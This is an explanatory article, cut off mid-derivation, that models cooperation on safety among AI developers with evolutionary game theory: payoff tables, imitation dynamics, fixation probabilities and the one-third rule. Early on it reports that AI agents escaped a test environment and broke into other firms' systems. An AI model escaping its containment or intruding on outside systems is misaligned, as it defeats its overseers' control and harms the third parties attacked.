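# Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics as a model of cooperation among AI developers and other stakeholders

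## The dilemma facing AI developers and the idea of strategies spreading by imitation

Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics is the mathematical study of how behaviors spread through a finite population whose members copy one another, with chance affecting who copies whom. Biologists developed much of it to explain cooperation among animals and microbes, and economists used similar tools to explain conventions. Since 2019, researchers have applied it to companies and laboratories that build AI, asking when careful conduct can start to spread among competitors and whether it lasts.

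Being careful takes money and time. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other firms. In the following weeks it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. A month later, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), the company decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds.

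In the model, two equally strong developers each decide whether to pay for precautions like these (Safe) or skip them (Unsafe). Each developer's payoff depends on both choices, and π(A,B) denotes the payoff to a player using strategy A against one using B.

### Three games

Suppose that precautions cost a developer 2 on balance and bring its rival 6, because the rival gets a slower competitor and an industry with fewer scandals. (These numbers are invented, like all those in the tables here.) Each row gives one developer's own payoff:

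| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | −2 |
| **Unsafe** | 6 | 0 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. A developer earns 2 more by choosing Unsafe, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore skip the precautions and earn 0, although each would have earned 4 if both had taken them. Unsafe/Unsafe is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices in which neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone.

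Change a single number. If customers and regulators can tell the two firms apart, a developer that cuts corners beside a careful rival might earn 3 instead of 6:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | −2 |
| **Unsafe** | 3 | 0 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, since Safe is now the best response to Safe and Unsafe is still the best response to Unsafe. Both developers prefer the equilibrium in which both play Safe, but they may not reach it, because playing Safe against an Unsafe rival gives the worst payoff in the table. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B when A does better against a rival equally likely to play either, which means π(A,A) + π(A,B) exceeds π(B,A) + π(B,B). Safe scores 4 − 2 = 2 and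 Unsafe scores 3 + 0 = 3, so Unsafe is risk-dominant. Safe is the better choice only when a developer believes the probability that its rival will play Safe is greater than two-thirds.

The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck behind the same drift, each hoping that the other will shovel. Say the precaution is a testing method that either developer can build and both can use. It is worth 6 to each and costs 4 to build, which they split if both take part:

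| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | 2 |
| **Unsafe** | 6 | 0 |

Each developer's best choice is now the opposite of its rival's. In the Nash equilibria where neither player randomises, one developer does the work and the other free-rides.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But this pressure shows only that being the lone careful developer is worse than racing along with everyone else, which is also true in a stag hunt. Telling the two games apart requires knowing whether a company whose rivals had really stopped would rather stop too, as in a stag hunt, or take the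 lead, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

There is weak evidence about whether developers face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the terms that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has set out for a meaningful pause. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had. Checking is valuable in a stag hunt, where a developer that is sure of its rival's restraint does best to match it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, checking achieves nothing without a penalty, because Unsafe still yields 6 rather than 4 when the rival is known to have stopped. Anthropic's terms are what one would expect from a company in a stag hunt, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain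 from persuading its rivals to stop and might propose the same terms.

OpenAI's two-week pause looks more like the snowdrift game. The company paused because of an incident of its own and did not make the pause conditional on what its competitors did, so at least some precautions seem to benefit the developer that takes them. No one knows how far this holds for a year-long pause.

The payoffs also depend on how a company exercises caution. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which one laboratory stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. This brings the −2 in the tables closer to 0. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise a conditional pause than an unconditional one. A conditional promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals'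 activities, informed by game theory, which companies tend not to do.

### Copying instead of calculating

That last doubt points to a general weakness of classical game theory, which assumes that players work out their best choice knowing that everyone else is doing the same. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that even two players can get lost in this reasoning, as A thinks about B, who is thinking about A, and so on. Evolutionary game theory instead considers a population in which each member has a strategy that it simply uses. Strategies that earn more become more common.

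In biology, successful strategies spread because the animals that use them leave more offspring. Among people and organisations, they can spread by imitation. An actor only has to see roughly how well others are doing and be willing to copy them. It doesn't need to know the payoff table or why a successful strategy works.

The standard mathematical form of the idea is the replicator equation. Let x be the share of a very large population that plays Safe, and let members meet at random. The average payoff to Safe is then

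πₛ = x·π(Safe,Safe) + (1 − x)·π(Safe,Unsafe),

and the average payoff to Unsafe, πᵤ, has the same form with Unsafe in the first place. The equation makes a strategy grow in proportion to its share and to its lead over the population average π̄:

dx/dt = x(πₛ − π̄), where π̄ = xπₛ + (1 − x)πᵤ.

Putting the second expression into the first gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(πₛ − πᵤ).

Because of the bracket at the end, Safe spreads when it earns more than Unsafe. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves alike, because an actor changes only by copying someone who behaves differently. Traulsen and Hauert note that the equation describes imitation when actors switch to better-performing strategies with a probability proportional to the gain they expect.

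In the prisoner's dilemma above, πₛ − πᵤ equals −2 for every value of x, so the share of Safe always declines, and no policy of the developers' own can reverse this. In the exact solution of the equation, a Safe share that starts at 90% falls to 55% after one unit of time, 14% after two and 2% after three.

For the stag hunt the difference is 3x − 2, which is zero at x = 2/3. Safe earns more and spreads to everyone if its share starts above 2/3, and dies out if it starts below. Both outcomes are stable, and x = 2/3 is an unstable tipping point between them. In any coordination game, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that wins from the larger range of starting points. Here that is Unsafe, which wins from two-thirds of them.

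The snowdrift game reverses the signs, making the difference 2 − 4x. Safe therefore spreads when it is rare and declines when it is common, and the population settles with half of it playing Safe. The average payoff is then 3, which is more than the 0 everyone would earn if all were careless but less than the 4 they would earn if all played Safe.

### What the equation leaves out

The replicator equation leaves out chance, which is reasonable for a very large population but doubtful for a small one. Traulsen and Hauert simulated a game in which one strategy is always better, starting with 20% of the population using that strategy. Repeated runs stayed close together in a population of 10,000, much as the equation predicts, but soon spread widely in a population of 100. The random part of the change in a strategy's share shrinks only in proportion to 1/√Z, where Z is the number of actors who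 can copy one another.

Actors also misjudge how well a competitor is doing, or copy the wrong thing, and so sometimes switch to a strategy that earns less than the one they had. Models of AI development usually represent these mistakes with the Fermi rule, a formula that makes copying a better performer likely but never certain. Actors also occasionally try something that nobody around them is doing. The replicator equation cannot represent this, because once x reaches 0 it stays there.

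In the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, these omissions have a limited effect, at least in a fairly large population, because noise scatters the population around the equilibrium the equation predicts. In the stag hunt, noise can change which outcome the population reaches. The equation has two stable equilibria and no way to move from one to the other, but a run of errors or experiments can push the population past the tipping point, after which copying carries it to the other equilibrium.

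If ten developers each play the stag hunt against the other nine, Safe and Unsafe earn the same when exactly eight developers are Safe. The figure is eight rather than two-thirds of ten because a developer doesn't play against itself, which matters in small groups. If all ten are careful and three lapse at about the same time, Unsafe earns more and the rest have reason to follow. If all ten are careless, nine would have to turn careful together before Safe earned more. With 1,000 developers, it would take 333 lapses at about the same time to undo universal care, which would hardly ever happen by chance. So the small size of the AI industry makes chance more important, and in this example chance favours the careless outcome.

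The theory came to include such effects over several decades. John Maynard Smith and George Price began it in 1973 with an analysis of animal contests (Han, 2023, *Evolutionary game theory*). In 1990 Dean Foster and Peyton Young added continual random shocks and asked where a population would spend its time as the shocks became very small. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob showed that in two-strategy coordination games where players rarely experiment, the population is almost always at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the other one would give everyone a higher payoff. In 2004 Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki, Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg calculated the chance that, in a small population, one cooperator's strategy takes over a group of defectors, an event biologists call fixation. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019)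 first applied the theory to AI, setting out a research programme and a preliminary model of a development race. A fuller race model followed, as did a model by Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni in which actors benefit from adopting ethics norms only once enough others have.

### What the terms mean for AI developers

The model's terms come from biology and need to be reinterpreted when the actors are organisations. The *population* is the set of actors who watch and copy one another. Han and colleagues use 100 development teams in their calculations, and Han suggests that the teams could equally be companies or nations. This choice affects the population's size, since individual researchers number in the thousands while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The calculation with ten developers shows how much depends on that size.

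A *strategy* is a standing policy rather than a single decision. It may be fixed, such as "always take precautions", or it may depend on what others do. For example, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company promises to confirm first that the risks have changed and to remain more protective.

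*Payoff* means whatever makes others want to copy a strategy. For a company this could be revenue, investment or a lead over competitors; for a researcher, perhaps citations and job offers. Han and colleagues describe it as fitness or social success. It does not measure public benefit, and harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it also hurts the developer, for example through lost customers or a fine. Han and colleagues argue that AI differs from climate change, where everyone shares the loss if the group fails. In their race model, a disaster wipes out the winning team's gains, and the risk of disaster grows with the number of precautions that team skipped.

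*Mutation* is the experiment described above, in which an actor tries a strategy at random instead of imitating anyone. It might come from a new chief executive with strong convictions or a start-up that has never learned the industry's habits. Something close to a mutation followed by imitation took place in September 2026. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would give independent evaluators continuous access much like an employee's, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea great and said his company would do the same. The example fits only loosely, because Amodei's step was part of a published plan and hardly random, and Altman agreed to copy it before anyone could have seen whether it benefited Anthropic. Any theory built on imitation has difficulty accounting for companies that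 plan ahead in this way. The models start with a simpler case, in which one developer has changed its policy and the others can see the resulting payoff.

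## How one strategy takes over a finite population

Suppose that nine of ten developers skip precautions and the tenth has just begun to take them. All ten compete with one another, and each can see roughly how the others are doing. The payoffs are a variant of the stag hunt:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 3 | 2 |

Both payoffs against an unsafe rival are 2 higher than in the earlier stag hunt. Since the increase is the same for Safe and Unsafe, the replicator equation gives the same dynamics for both games, with a tipping point at a population two-thirds Safe. In a very large population, a lone Safe developer would therefore have no chance of spreading its strategy. Among ten developers it has some chance, which can be calculated exactly from the copying process.

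### One step of copying

Let k of the Z actors use strategy A and the other Z − k use B. Everyone plays everyone else once, but nobody plays itself, so an A user meets k − 1 other A users and Z − k users of B. The average payoffs are

π_A(k) = [(k − 1)·π(A,A) + (Z − k)·π(A,B)] / (Z − 1)

π_B(k) = [k·π(B,A) + (Z − k − 1)·π(B,B)] / (Z − 1).

If only one of ten developers plays Safe, it earns 0 on average, and each of its unsafe rivals earns (3 + 8 × 2)/9, or about 2.11.

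Each step begins with a random draw of two actors. The first may change its strategy, and the second serves as its role model. Under the Fermi rule, the first copies the second with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (role model's payoff − own payoff))).

If the actor and the role model earn the same, the actor copies the role model with probability one half. If the role model earns 1 more, the probability is 0.525 when β, the intensity of selection, is 0.1, and 0.731 when β is 1. If the role model earns less, the probability is below one half but above zero.

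The number k changes only when the two actors use different strategies. For k to rise by one, the first actor must be a B user, which has probability (Z − k)/Z, the role model must be an A user, which has probability k/Z, and the first must then copy the second. Multiplying these gives the probability that k rises, T⁺, and the same reasoning gives the probability that it falls, T⁻:

T⁺(k) = (k/Z) · ((Z − k)/Z) · 1/(1 + exp(−β[π_A(k) − π_B(k)]))

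T⁻(k) = (k/Z) · ((Z − k)/Z) · 1/(1 + exp(+β[π_A(k) − π_B(k)])).

For the lone Safe developer with β = 0.1, T⁺ is 0.09 × 0.447, or 0.040, and T⁻ is 0.09 × 0.553, or 0.050. Nothing changes in the other 91% of steps. So although this developer earns nothing while its rivals earn more than 2, it is only slightly more likely to abandon Safe than to have a rival copy it.

At β = 0 payoffs make no difference and k changes at random, which biologists call neutral drift. When β is small, the probability of copying is close to ½ + (β/4) × (the payoff difference), so payoffs have a small effect and copying is mostly random. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) uses the Fermi rule to cover the whole range from drift to strict imitation with one formula. It adds up an actor's payoffs from all its games instead of averaging them, so its β is on a different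 scale. In a population of 20, β = 0.1 in that paper is equivalent to β = 1.9 here.

When β is very large, an actor copies any role model that earns more and none that earns less, a rule known as "imitate the better". *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2009) points out that the direction of each change is then certain, but its timing is still random.

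"Imitate the better" differs from the rational rule of best response, in which an actor works out which strategy would give it the highest payoff against the current population and adopts it even if nobody else has. If ten unsafe developers play the snowdrift game, any one of them would gain by building the shared testing method, since it would get a payoff of 2 instead of 0. A population of best responders would therefore soon contain a builder, but a population of imitators never would, at any β, because it has no builder to copy. Traulsen and Hauert call imitation dynamics of this kind non-innovative.

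Biologists more often use the Moran process. One individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an individual picked at random. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, describe the same step as learning, in which a random individual decides to update its strategy and is more likely to pick a fitter individual as its teacher. Fitness is usually 1 − w + w × payoff, where w runs from 0 to 1 and sets the strength of selection, as β does in the Fermi rule. The Moran process depends on the ratio of two fitnesses, whereas the Fermi process depends only on the difference in payoffs. This makes the Fermi process easier to solve and lets it handle negative payoffs at any β. Under weak selection the two processes give the same results, up to a rescaling of β, as Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Role of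 the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, show for a broad family of fitness and imitation functions.

### The probability of taking over

If actors only copy and never experiment, a population in which everyone behaves alike stays that way. Every other population eventually ends up all A or all B. Let φ(k) be the probability that a population starting with k users of A ends with Z of them. Then φ(0) = 0 and φ(Z) = 1. In between, the population moves up, moves down or stays put, so

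φ(k) = T⁺(k)·φ(k + 1) + T⁻(k)·φ(k − 1) + [1 − T⁺(k) − T⁻(k)]·φ(k).

Collecting terms turns this into a statement about how much each extra user adds to A's chances:

φ(k + 1) − φ(k) = γ(k) · [φ(k) − φ(k − 1)], where γ(k) = T⁻(k)/T⁺(k).

The first user adds φ(1) − φ(0), which is just φ(1). This is the fixation probability of A, written ρ_A: the chance that a single A user ends with everyone using A. The second user adds γ(1)·ρ_A, the third adds γ(1)·γ(2)·ρ_A, and so on. Together the Z additions must take the probability from 0 to 1. Therefore

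ρ_A = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)···γ(Z − 1)].

When payoffs make no difference, T⁺ equals T⁻, every γ is 1, and the bracket is a sum of Z ones, so ρ_A is 1/Z. This also follows without algebra, because one of the Z actors' strategies will eventually spread to everyone, and each actor's strategy is equally likely to do so.

A single B user starts from k = Z − 1, and it takes over if A fails from there. That probability is 1 − φ(Z − 1), which is the last of the Z additions. Dividing it by ρ_A leaves

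ρ_B / ρ_A = γ(1)·γ(2)···γ(Z − 1).

All of this holds for any process in which k changes by at most one at a time. The Fermi rule adds a simplification. The ratio of its two copying probabilities is γ(k) = exp(−β[π_A(k) − π_B(k)]), and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents:

ρ_B / ρ_A = exp(−β × the sum of π_A(k) − π_B(k) from k = 1 to k = Z − 1).

So the ratio depends only on the total of A's leads and deficits over every possible mixture of the two strategies. A deficit when A is rare counts exactly as much as an equal deficit when A is common. Putting in the average payoffs and adding up gives

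sum = ½ [(Z − 2)·π(A,A) + Z·π(A,B) − Z·π(B,A) − (Z − 2)·π(B,B)].

A single A user is therefore more likely to take over a population of B users than the reverse when

**(Z − 2)·π(A,A) + Z·π(A,B) > Z·π(B,A) + (Z − 2)·π(B,B).**

β has dropped out. It determines how far apart the two probabilities are but not which is larger. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, prove that the same inequality also decides which strategy is more common in the long run when actors sometimes experiment. Their proof requires that payoffs from different games add up and that only payoff differences affect copying. The standard Moran process fails the second requirement, so there the inequality is reliable only under weak selection.

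In a large population the difference between Z and Z − 2 hardly matters, and the inequality becomes π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B), which is the condition for A to be risk-dominant. Here the condition arises even though players hold no beliefs about what their rivals will do.

In a small population, the two missing games can change which strategy is more common. Antal and colleagues give an example in which A earns 10 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 11 against A and 1 against B. A is more common in populations of 19 or more, B is more common in populations of 17 or fewer, and the two are equally common in a population of 18.

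The missing games also put generosity at a disadvantage. For example, a precaution might add 2 to each rival's payoff without changing its user's, so that either strategy earns 3 against a Safe rival and 1 against an Unsafe one. A best responder would be indifferent between the strategies, and under the replicator equation their shares would not change. But a Safe developer doesn't play against itself, so each Unsafe developer has one more Safe rival to benefit from than a Safe developer has. Imitation favors developers that earn more than others, so withholding the benefit from rivals helps Unsafe spread. For a Moran process in which fitness equals payoff, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) calculated in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* that a single Safe user takes over with probability 1/(2Z) and a single Unsafe user with probability 3/(2Z).

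### Ten developers, worked to the end

In the opening example, Safe's lead over Unsafe with k Safe developers is (3k − 22)/9. It is negative up to k = 7 and positive from k = 8. The table adds up the leads and computes each term in the formula for ρ, with β = 0.1:

| Safe developers (k) | Safe's lead | Running total | exp(−0.1 × running total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.11 | −2.11 | 1.235 |
| 2 | −1.78 | −3.89 | 1.475 |
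| 3 | −1.44 | −5.33 | 1.705 |
| 4 | −1.11 | −6.44 | 1.905 |
| 5 | −0.78 | −7.22 | 2.059 |
| 6 | −0.44 | −7.67 | 2.153 |
| 7 | −0.11 | −7.78 | 2.177 |
| 8 | 0.22 | −7.56 | 2.129 |
| 9 | 0.56 | −7.00 | 2.014 |

The last column adds up to 16.85, so one Safe newcomer among nine unsafe developers takes over with probability 1/17.85, or about 0.056. The bottom entry, 2.014, is the ratio of the two fixation probabilities, so one Unsafe newcomer among nine safe developers takes over with probability 2.014 × 0.056, or about 0.113. Under pure chance, each probability would be 0.1. The inequality also favors Unsafe, which scores 10 × 3 + 8 × 2 = 46, while Safe scores 8 × 4 + 10 × 0 = 32.

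So Unsafe is twice as likely to displace Safe as the reverse, even though ten safe developers earn 4 per game and ten unsafe ones earn 2. A new strategy has to pass through every mixture of the two before everyone has switched, and in most of those mixtures the Safe developers earn little because most of their rivals are unsafe.

Safe falls 14 points short in this inequality, and a large enough increase in either of its two payoffs would reverse the result. The payoff for mutual safety counts eight times, so it would have to rise from 4 to more than 5.75. The payoff to a Safe developer facing an unsafe rival counts ten times, so raising it from 0 to just over 1.4 would be enough. Per point of payoff, then, protecting the developer that moves first helps Safe slightly more in this game than rewarding an industry that has already become safe. Irving's version of a unilateral pause is an attempt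 to raise the first mover's payoff.

The outcome also depends on how closely developers follow payoffs:

| β | One Safe newcomer takes over | One Unsafe newcomer takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.112 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.0003 |

As β grows, Safe's chance of taking over falls sharply, while Unsafe's rises at first and then falls sharply too. Both patterns follow from the tipping point, which is the number of Safe developers at which the two strategies earn the same, here 22/3, or about 7.3. A lone Unsafe developer faces nine Safe rivals who earn more than it does, and two of them must copy it against their own interest before Unsafe earns more. A lone Safe developer needs seven such mistakes. When β is moderate, two mistakes happen easily but seven do not. When β is very large, mistakes are so rare that the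 existing strategy stays in place. Altrock and Traulsen prove more generally that, in a coordination game with infinite β, a strategy is certain to take over if it starts above its tipping point and never does if it starts below.

Close attention to payoffs is not enough to make an industry of safe developers secure. A very large β helps safe development persist only where it is already established, and it helps careless development persist even more.

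### The one-third rule

The inequality above compares A with B. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, compared A with chance instead, asking when ρ_A exceeds 1/Z. The full formula is too complicated to answer this in general, but weak selection makes it manageable. In the notation used here, for small β,

ρ_A ≈ 1/Z + (β/6Z) · [(Z − 2)·π(A,A) + (2Z − 1)·π(A,B) − (Z + 1)·π(B,A) − (2Z − 4)·π(B,B)].

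A beats chance when the bracket is positive. In a large population this means

π(A,A) + 2·π(A,B) > π(B,A) + 2·π(B,B),

so A must do better than B against a mixture of one-third A and two-thirds B. In a coordination game, that is the same as requiring A's tipping point to lie below a one-third share. This is the one-third rule.

*The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explains where the fraction comes from. Most attempts to take over fail early, so the population spends most of an attempt in states where the newcomer's strategy is rare. Starting from one newcomer under neutral drift, the expected number of changes that occur while j actors use the new strategy is 2(Z − j)/Z. With ten actors, this is 1.8 while one actor uses the new strategy and 0.2 while nine do. When each state is weighted by this number, an average of two out of three opponents use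 the old strategy. Weak selection barely changes how often each state occurs, so payoffs against this average mixture determine whether the new strategy is more likely to take over than it would be by chance.

The rule needs a large population and weak selection, which here means that Z × β is far below 1, so a small β is not enough by itself. For the ten developers, Unsafe's tipping point in a large population is exactly one-third, a borderline case, and the exact bracket is +9 at every population size. The approximation then gives 0.115 for Unsafe and 0.045 for Safe, compared with true values of 0.113 and 0.056. Both estimates are on the correct side of 0.1, but the one for Safe is some way off because Z × β is 1, even though β is small.

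With β still at 0.1 but 100 developers, one Unsafe newcomer takes over with a probability of about 0.005, half the chance value of 0.01, and one Safe newcomer with a probability of about 0.00003. Both probabilities are now below chance, although the ratio of Unsafe's to Safe's has grown from 2 to 181. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring found that this is general in the Moran process. When both strategies are best replies to themselves, both fixation probabilities shrink exponentially as the population grows. Ohtsuki and colleagues add that stronger selection only makes the condition stricter, so making payoffs count for more cannot help a strategy beat chance in a large population if its tipping point is above one-third.

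The rule does not depend much on how actors copy. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) shows that it holds for any imitation process in which actors with equal payoffs sometimes copy each other and a small payoff lead raises the probability of being copied in proportion to its size. It can fail if actors hardly react to small differences, for example if the probability depends on the cube of the payoff difference. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) finds that it can also fail in simulations where the number of actors grows, which limits how well it applies to an industry that new firms keep entering.

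### Three meanings of "cooperation invades"

Papers in this field often report that cooperation can "invade" a population of defectors. This may mean that a lone cooperator earns more than the defectors around it. It may mean that the cooperator's fixation probability is above 1/Z, or that this probability is higher than that of a lone defector among cooperators. These claims can come apart, as they do in the games used so far. The table takes the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game from the previous section and those of the stag hunt from this one, with ten developers and β = 0.1:

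| Game | Lone Safe earns | Its unsafe rivals earn | One Safe newcomer takes over | One Unsafe newcomer takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2.00 | 0.67 | 0.023 | 0.252 |
| Stag hunt | 0.00 | 2.11 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| Snowdrift | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.104 | 0.156 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, Safe meets none of the three definitions. In the snowdrift game, a lone Safe developer earns three times as much as its rivals and has a slightly better than 0.1 chance of taking over, so Safe invades by two of the definitions. But Unsafe is 1.5 times as likely to take over from Safe as Safe is from Unsafe, because each strategy does well when rare and Unsafe does so by a larger margin. In larger populations that play this kind of game, the two strategies coexist for a very long time before either takes over, so fixation probabilities are a poor guide to what an observer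 would see.

The stag hunt shows the opposite combination if Unsafe is the newcomer. One Unsafe developer among nine safe ones earns 3.00, while each of the others earns 3.56. Yet it is more likely to take over than it would be if payoffs had no effect, and more likely than a single safe developer among nine Unsafe ones. An industry could see its only Unsafe developer underperform and wrongly conclude that unsafe development poses no threat. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* proves that, at every finite population size, payoffs can work against a newcomer at first but still favour its eventual takeover.

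A strategy can also be more likely to take over than its rival even when neither does better than chance. Taylor and colleagues study a coordination game in which A earns 2.9 against A and 1.8 against B, while B earns 2.2 against A and 2 against B. Fitness equals payoff, so selection is not weak. A lone A user is more likely to take over than chance would predict in populations of 10 to 76. From 77 upward, neither strategy does better than chance, although a lone A user is still more likely to take over than a lone B user. A's tipping point of two-ninths satisfies the one-third rule, but that rule requires weak selection, a condition that no longer holds in large populations.

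The best-known claim that cooperation can invade is that it beats chance, meaning its fixation probability exceeds 1/Z. Nowak and colleagues considered a repeated prisoner's dilemma between unconditional defectors and players of tit-for-tat, who cooperate first and then copy the other's last move. With their payoffs and ten rounds per game, tit-for-tat earns 30 against itself and 9 against a defector, while a defector earns 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against another defector. A lone tit-for-tat player always earns less than the defectors, but the tipping point is a share of only 1/17, so under weak selection tit-for-tat beats chance in any population of four or more. Nowak and colleagues also use "invading" in the narrower sense of earning more when rare. They call a strategy evolutionarily stable in a finite population only if a lone newcomer earns less than the residents and also has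 a fixation probability below 1/Z. Universal defection fails the second condition here, so it is not stable.

In games with more than two players, such as LaCroix and Mohseni's model of ethics norms, a strategy can still be more likely to fix than a neutral one without being more likely to fix than its rival. According to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), A has the higher fixation probability in a large population under weak selection if its payoffs, summed over every possible number of A users among the other players in the group, exceed B's. A can meet this condition even if its payoff exceeds B's only when most of the group uses A, provided that those gains are larger than its combined losses when fewer do.

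## What mutation adds: the population's long-run behaviour

If the ten developers only copy one another, they eventually all play Safe or all play Unsafe, and after that nothing can change. Traulsen and colleagues point out that this happens even in the snowdrift game, where the replicator equation predicts that both strategies survive forever.

When payoffs have no effect, the population becomes uniform fairly quickly. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, calculate that a newcomer's strategy takes 2Z(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(Z − 1)) steps on average to die out or take over, about 57 for ten developers. If it takes over, it needs 2Z(Z − 1) steps on average, here 180, or 18 decisions per developer. Antal and Scheuring proved that in any two-strategy game, successful newcomers take equally long on average whichever of the two strategies they play.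 In the ten-developer game at β = 0.1, a Safe newcomer is half as likely to take over as an Unsafe one, but when it succeeds, it takes the same time on average.

With mutation, the developer drawn at each step chooses Safe or Unsafe at random with probability μ and imitates as before with probability 1 − μ. A uniform population no longer stays uniform, because each step switches one member to the other strategy with probability μ/2. As long as μ is above zero and β is finite, the population can move from any number of Safe developers to any other. It never settles in one state, but the share of time it spends in each state converges to a fixed value, whatever the starting point. These shares are the stationary distribution.

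### When mutation is rare

Suppose that mutations are so rare that each newcomer's strategy has died out or taken over before the next newcomer appears. The population is then almost always uniform. It jumps from all Unsafe to all Safe with probability (μ/2)·ρ_S per step, and back with probability (μ/2)·ρ_U, where ρ_S and ρ_U are the fixation probabilities of a Safe and an Unsafe newcomer. Over a long period there must be as many jumps one way as the other, so

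share of time all Safe = ρ_S / (ρ_S + ρ_U).

The mutation probability cancels out. For the ten developers, ρ_U/ρ_S is exp(7β), which is 2.01 at β = 0.1 and 33.1 at β = 0.5. All ten are therefore Unsafe about 67% of the time at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.5.

μ cancels only because both kinds of mutation are equally likely. If Safe developers experimented half as often as Unsafe ones, the industry would be safe half of the time at β = 0.1, with no change in anyone's payoffs. At β = 0.5 they would have to experiment 33 times less often to achieve the same.

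With more strategies, the jumps form a matrix. Let m be the probability per step that a given new strategy appears in a uniform population, and let ρ(A→B) be the probability that a single B user takes over a population of A users. For three strategies, the probabilities of moving from the state in each row to the state in each column are:

| | All A | All B | All C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All A** | 1 − m[ρ(A→B) + ρ(A→C)] | m·ρ(A→B) | m·ρ(A→C) |
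| **All B** | m·ρ(B→A) | 1 − m[ρ(B→A) + ρ(B→C)] | m·ρ(B→C) |
| **All C** | m·ρ(C→A) | m·ρ(C→B) | 1 − m[ρ(C→A) + ρ(C→B)] |

The long-run shares are the three numbers that add up to 1 and stay unchanged when the matrix is applied once. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that the true stationary distribution approaches these shares as mutation becomes rarer. The population contains exactly two strategies for a share of time proportional to the mutation probability, and three or more for a still smaller share, so its behaviour with three or more strategies has no effect on the limit. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”*, extended the result to a wider class of imitation processes. Using the matrix greatly reduces the computation, because a population of 100 with four strategies has 176,851 possible compositions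 but only twelve fixation probabilities to calculate.

Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each the best reply to itself. Everyone gets a payoff of 1 if all use the first, 2.5 if all use the second and 4 if all use the third. Under a Moran process with ten actors, the population spends 72% of its time with everyone using the first strategy and 22% with everyone using the third. With fifty actors, it spends 92% of its time with everyone using the third. Fudenberg and Imhof then made users of the second strategy a hundred times less likely to experiment. The share of time that everyone spent using the second strategy rose from 6% to 87% with ten actors, but stayed below 1% with fifty. In a small industry, anything that makes careful developers slow to reconsider may therefore matter as much as their payoffs.

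### The full chain

When mutation is not rare, the population has to be followed through every value of k, the number of Safe developers. The probabilities of gaining and losing one are now

T⁺(k) = (1 − μ) · (k/Z) · ((Z − k)/Z) · 1/(1 + exp(−β[π_S(k) − π_U(k)])) + (μ/2) · (Z − k)/Z

T⁻(k) = (1 − μ) · (k/Z) · ((Z − k)/Z) · 1/(1 + exp(+β[π_S(k) − π_U(k)])) + (μ/2) · k/Z.

Let ψ(k) be the long-run share of time with k Safe developers. Since k changes by at most one per step, every move from k to k + 1 has to be undone before it can happen again. The two moves are therefore equally frequent in the long run, and ψ(k)·T⁺(k) = ψ(k + 1)·T⁻(k + 1). Applying this repeatedly from k = 0 gives

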